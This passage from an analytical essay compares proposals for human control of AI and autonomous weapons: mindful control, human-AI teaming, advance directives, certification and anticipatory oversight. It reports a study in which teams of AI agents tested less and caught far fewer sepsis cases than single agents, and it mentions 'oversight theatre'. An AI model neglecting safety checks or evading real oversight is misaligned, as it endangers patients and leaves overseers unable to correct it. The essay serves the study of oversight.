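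Companies and governments can also avoid the question of who is in charge by describing AI as something that nobody controls, even though a machine that ignores the public may be following its owner's instructions exactly. Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, argue that such sensational talk obscures how people could govern the technology.

Nobody can verify the values of a general or a chief executive either, so the argument from uncertainty supports keeping a fallible check on the people who control a machine as much as on the machine itself. The word "appropriate" in Anthropic's rule is therefore important, because a model that accepted oversight from anyone with the password would be safe only when the right people had it.

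Dividing control creates risks that depend on what each person is allowed to do. Suppose three officials share control of a machine, and each has a 2% chance of misusing their power in a given year, independently of the others. If any one of them can start it, the chance that somebody does so wrongly is about 6%. If all three must agree, that chance falls to 0.0008%, but any one of them can then block it, so the chance that somebody wrongly keeps it switched off is about 6%. Requiring agreement makes sense for a machine that does little harm by standing idle, but it may be a bad choice for weapons that protect a city under attack. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because three officials who owe their jobs to the same president may all give way to the same pressure.

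## Proposals to repair or replace the ideal

A rule that three officials must agree is of little use to a crew with a minute to decide, so researchers have proposed other remedies, ranging from changing one word in a treaty to having a commander sign detailed instructions before each mission. Some are presented as abandoning human control, but they usually move it to an earlier time or a different person. We can find where each proposal places control by asking who would set the air-defence battery's goals, who could stop it, and who would answer for a wrong launch.

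### Changing the adjective

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Michel (2026) blames much of the deadlock in the UN talks on the word "meaningful". Michel finds the word vague because some campaigners take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises some control by writing the targeting code. Michel also finds it passive, because an operator can have a kill switch and never touch it.

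Michel would prefer the term "mindful human control" to "meaningful human control". A mindful operator is present and undistracted, and notices when tiredness or bias is affecting their judgement. The weapon's interface could help, for instance by making the operator check another source for nearby civilians before approving an attack. After a wrong launch, investigators could ask whether the operator had paid attention or simply trusted the machine. Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the term, in which case mindfulness could still serve as a test of whether control is meaningful.

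Defenders of the old phrase, "meaningful human control", have several replies. Roff and Moyes deliberately left the required amount of control to politics, so the vagueness gives states something to negotiate. The Delft researchers have made the phrase more precise. Their requirement that people be aware of their moral responsibility, summarised in TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics*, already includes some mindfulness. Researchers can also study the idea in experiments, as Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) did in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* with teams that sort patients in a pandemic.

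The talks are evidence against Michel's diagnosis. The experts' draft uses "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful", and when states agreed in November to start work on an instrument, some objected to the word "negotiate". A government that doesn't want binding rules could object to "mindful" too.

For the air-defence crew, Michel's proposal makes the ideal stricter. The commander would still decide whether to give the order, but would have to think before giving it. Michel counts it as an advantage that nobody can rush a mindful act, but with four seconds until impact, the commander would have to act without being mindful or let the missile through. The standard could also put too much blame on the operator. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the software partly because the Army had trained them to, and a test of their state of mind could miss that.

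Bode prefers the term "human agency", which draws attention to everyone who shapes a decision, but a treaty would still have to specify which of them can stop the weapon.

### Teammates instead of supervisors

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) proposes changing the human's job. Under the traditional approach, supervisory control, a person plans a task, programs a computer to do it, monitors the computer, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked such arrangements on a ten-level scale. At the first level, the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At the tenth, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Sheridan later said he had offered the scale only as a way to think about machines, but armies and companies used it to divide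 up work.

Tsamados and colleagues argue that a fixed division of work suits foundation models badly. These general-purpose AI models, trained on vast amounts of data, behave unpredictably and can't reliably detect when a task is beyond them, but they also depend on people to write prompts and check the results. A supervisor has only "negative control", which means correcting the machine when something goes wrong. Tsamados and colleagues want people to have "positive control" as well, by contributing throughout to what the system does.

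They set four requirements for a team of people and machines:

- Its members share a picture of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
- They communicate in both directions, including about doubts and malfunctions.
- They can commit to an action, so that the others know what to expect and notice any departure from it.
- They build up conventions by working together repeatedly.

*Who is controlling whom?* describes a case in which the operator's role could make a difference. A drone that may be carrying a bomb flies over a city towards a stadium. An AI system calculates where defenders could bring it down with the least harm, and an operator confirms the site or picks another. As a supervisor, the operator becomes involved only after the system has calculated a site. As a teammate, the operator could have told the system earlier that a street market was open, and the system could have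 shown how old its population data was.

Commitment might have saved the F-18 pilot in 2003. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" didn't know that this would let the battery fire. If the battery had been committed to holding fire until somebody gave a separate order, preparing the launchers would have been harmless.

In such a team the commander still sets the goals, since people must be able to revise the machine's goals and constraints while it works. It is less clear who can stop the machine. Roles shift during an operation, so the operator may think the software is screening out false tracks when that is now the operator's job. Responsibility for harm gets the least attention. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that research on teaming has concentrated on performance and lacks clear measures of whether a team behaves legally and ethically. They also cite a review of 76 experiments,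 most of them done in laboratories with simulated tasks.

Their proposal restates the ideal, because they want teamwork to produce human control. A critic such as Köhler, who regards these machines as instruments, could object that "team" suggests an equality that doesn't exist, since a court can try the commander but not the software. A team can also cooperate perfectly toward a goal that none of its human members would have chosen, so good teamwork alone doesn't show that people are in control.

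### Six channels of influence

Soltanzadeh defines agency as impact and rejects control as a description of decisions that people and machines make together. He proposes instead to examine six channels through which anyone or anything can affect a system.

| Channel | Example from the air-defence battery |
|---|---|
| Goal setting | The commander decides to destroy an object |
| Sensation | The radar and its operator detect the object |
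| Evaluation | The software labels it hostile |
| Action | The interceptor hits it |
| Design | Engineers chose the threshold for "hostile" |
| Regulation | The ministry wrote the rules on when to fire |

The first four channels operate while the crew uses the battery. Soltanzadeh sees the most room for people in design and regulation, which usually take place earlier and farther from the battery. Regulation includes a manager's code of conduct as well as national law, but he expects it to have little effect unless somebody enforces it.

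The list helps identify where a change would be useful. In the Tornado case, the crew had about a minute and no good second source of information, so telling them to exercise more control would have achieved little. The Army could have improved sensation by delivering the missing communications equipment, design by narrowing the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and regulation by tightening the rules for self-defence.

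But the list has no channel for stopping. A commander who cancels a launch changes the goal and then acts on the change, so Soltanzadeh can count a veto that somebody uses. An unused veto is harder to count, because he measures agency by actual impact rather than by what someone could have done. Suppose two batteries perform identically for a year, but only one has a working abort button, which its crew never had reason to press. Only that crew could have stopped a wrong launch, yet both crews had the same impact unless the button changed how somebody behaved.

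Soltanzadeh also leaves open how degrees of agency relate to responsibility. The software may have more impact than the commander even though it can't be held responsible for anything. His proposal therefore drops the word "control" for joint decisions and keeps much of the idea under the headings of design and regulation, but it gives up the reserve power to intervene.

### Certification before use

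On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds. Someone on an American radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighters didn't know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths.

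Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes this accident, which happened during Operation Provide Comfort, in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The F-15 pilots had full direct control over their missiles and still shot down the helicopters. She argues that pilots in such situations are under too much time pressure to weigh the evidence well, and that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

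She would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification" at two levels. At the strategic level, a senior official would certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions for attacking it. At the design level, engineers would have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies such targets, and responds to unexpected events, significantly better than people do. She thinks cruise missiles already meet this standard for well-mapped buildings and bridges. In 2019 she thought weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets didn't meet it, because nobody could predict when they would misidentify something.

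The standard is hard to meet even for simple errors. If soldiers attack the wrong object once in every 1,000 engagements, testers would need to see about 3,000 engagements without a mistake to be 95% confident that a weapon does better, because a weapon only as good as the soldiers would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in that many. The test engagements would also have to resemble those in war, when an enemy is trying to fool the weapon.

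The 1994 accident supports only part of her case. It shows that a human at the trigger isn't enough, but a certified weapon might have killed the same people, because the information that would have saved them never left the radar plane. To prevent such a failure, testers would have to certify the controllers and their communications along with the weapon. The same is true of the air-defence battery, whose radar could pass every test while the unit lacked a working link to headquarters.

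If testers did certify the whole battery, senior officials would set its goals by approving the types of target and the conditions. They would also answer for a bad choice of target. Cummings wants to end the American policy that protects manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they answer for the weapon's performance. This divides responsibility more clearly than the other proposals do. But a certificate gives nobody the power to stop a launch, and officials could withdraw it only after learning that something was wrong.

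Cummings calls meaningful human control "illusory", but she rejects only real-time control. She writes that the most meaningful form of human control is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. Her critics can reply that this confuses control with confidence. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* cites Merel Ekelhof's point that trusting a process is different from exercising meaningful control over it. Van Diggelen (2024) quotes a list of purposes people want human control to serve, including safety, accountability, human dignity and democratic consent. Certification could serve safety and accountability well, but a test score can't show that citizens consented to the weapon.

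### Instructions signed in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander write instructions for a particular deployment, whereas certification approves a weapon for a kind of use. The proposal is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves.

Devitt's "advance control directive" is for machines that are too fast, too slow or too numerous for a person to follow. The commander first works through simulations at a human pace. The simulations slow down a cyber-defence system that reacts in milliseconds, so that the commander can examine each decision, and speed up an underwater patrol on which almost nothing happens for weeks. Lawyers, engineers and experienced officers help the commander decide what the machine should do in each scenario. The directive then records, among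 other things, the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the missions it may perform, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for which functions.

For a night in automatic mode, the air-defence commander might authorise the battery to fire only at objects coming from the north on a ballistic path, and never within ten miles of a scheduled flight. The commander could also instruct it to hold fire if the radar and a second sensor disagree.

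The commander would thus set the goals and answer for them. Devitt suggests that senior commanders should also have to understand each directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. Whether a signature counts should depend on how the commander came to give it, just as a patient's directive carries less weight if the doctors gave them misleading information. A commander who saw only the simulations that went well, for example, wouldn't have made a free choice.

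Nobody could intervene during the period such a directive covers, so the battery would stop only under conditions the commander had thought of. Critics object to this loss of the ability to intervene. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons and the ability to deactivate them in time.

Devitt acknowledges another weakness. Researchers have found a great deal of evidence that advance care directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients didn't foresee. War plans have the same problem. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. This reply is reasonable for a rescue robot in a mine,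 one of Devitt's less controversial examples, but weaker for a weapon, because the enemy will be looking for whatever the commander left out.

The medical comparison also fails in an important way, because the commander signs a directive about other people's lives, not about his or her own body as a patient does. Devitt notes that commanders risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something terrible, but the people the missile hits haven't consented to anything. The directive can therefore justify holding the commander responsible, but it can't make the strike permissible in the way that a patient's consent makes treatment permissible.

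Devitt restates the ideal as command, which keeps a person responsible without requiring constant direct control. This fits the weaker version of the separateness premise, because the battery still serves the commander's goal. It also means the commander can't change that goal until morning.

### Instructions that people keep revising

Baum and colleagues' account of anticipatory oversight (September 2026) resembles Devitt's proposal, except that the person in charge keeps revising the normative agenda after inspecting the AI agent's record. They present this as a complement to intervening while the agent works.

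They explain why a written agenda matters more for a machine than for an employee. An employee learns a manager's priorities partly through training, experience and conversation, and the manager can ask whether the employee sees why something matters. An AI agent hasn't absorbed an organisation's habits in this way, and talking to it may not change how it behaves. So the person in charge has to write down much of what an employee would pick up.

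When something goes wrong, the method also helps to find out who should explain it:

| What failed | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The agenda left out something important | The person who wrote it |
| The software couldn't put the agenda into practice | The provider |
| The agent didn't follow the agenda | The provider |
| Nobody read the record properly | The person in charge, or the provider if the record was unreadable |

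If harm occurs even though nothing failed, the person in charge has to answer for it but is not to blame, as in Kiener's case of the careful lorry driver.

Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person overseeing one or more agents, so it does not cover the air-defence crew, with its operator, commander and ministry. If we treat the commander as that one person anyway, all three questions have clear answers under their method. The commander sets the goals through the agenda, the battery must hand control back when a track meets conditions listed in the agenda, and the commander or the manufacturer is accountable for harm.

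The revision would be harder to transfer to an air-defense battery. An agent that manages correspondence handles dozens of messages an hour, so its owner can learn from a few badly chosen refusals. A battery may fire once in a year, and its first mistake may kill an aircraft's crew. The commander would therefore have to inspect the labels the software gives to thousands of harmless tracks and look for patterns, such as a tendency to call slow aircraft hostile in bad weather. These inspections would catch some faults, but not those that appear only under attack.

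This proposal restates the ideal most openly, since Baum and colleagues offer it as a way to make a system track people's long-term reasons. They also raise the main objection, that an organisation could keep agendas, records and inspection schedules that satisfy a regulator without affecting what the agent does. They think their requirements make such "oversight theatre" easier to detect, but acknowledge that the method does not prevent it. The outcome also still depends partly on luck, because two equally careful commanders may write different agendas, and only one agenda may happen to cover the case that arises.

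### A safety lead among machines

All these proposals assume that somebody will notice a problem and act on it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why this often doesn't happen when AI agents do the work. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 while discharge cost $500. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, so the lowest possible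 average was (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two of the other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. Capability didn't predict the gap in general, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

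Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, found fewer dangers and were less likely to fix those they found. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap on the sepsis task from 24 points to about 4. The link was weaker on the news task.

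Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work, including a group chat and having agents review each other's code. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either. Naming one agent as safety lead with authority to change any part of the software worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

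There is some reason to expect a similar effect in teams of people and AI. Psychologists first described diffusion of responsibility in human bystanders, and *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* identifies it as a risk when organisations use AI without a clear theory of how people and machines should work together. If an operator assumes that the software has checked a track, while the software leaves the check to the operator, the team would fail in much the same way as the programmers.

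But the experiment tested no humans, and all five models came from one company. An AI safety lead can read the whole program without getting bored, while a human lead would face automation bias and the four-second limit. Srinivasan and colleagues also decided beforehand that catching more sepsis at a higher cost counted as the safe direction. In air defence, firing too readily can destroy an airliner, and holding fire too readily can allow part of the city to be destroyed, so somebody has to decide how to weigh these risks before a safety lead can do the job.

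The finding is compatible with human control but doesn't provide it. People set both goals in the experiment, and an AI agent with the title of safety lead served one of them better. No human gained the power to stop anything, and the agent can't be held accountable by a patient's family. If an army gave the role to a person in the air-defence crew, that person would need the power to hold fire, correct a label and have the software's criteria changed, which would be the equivalent of the agent's authority to change any file. An operator with the title but none of those powers would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.
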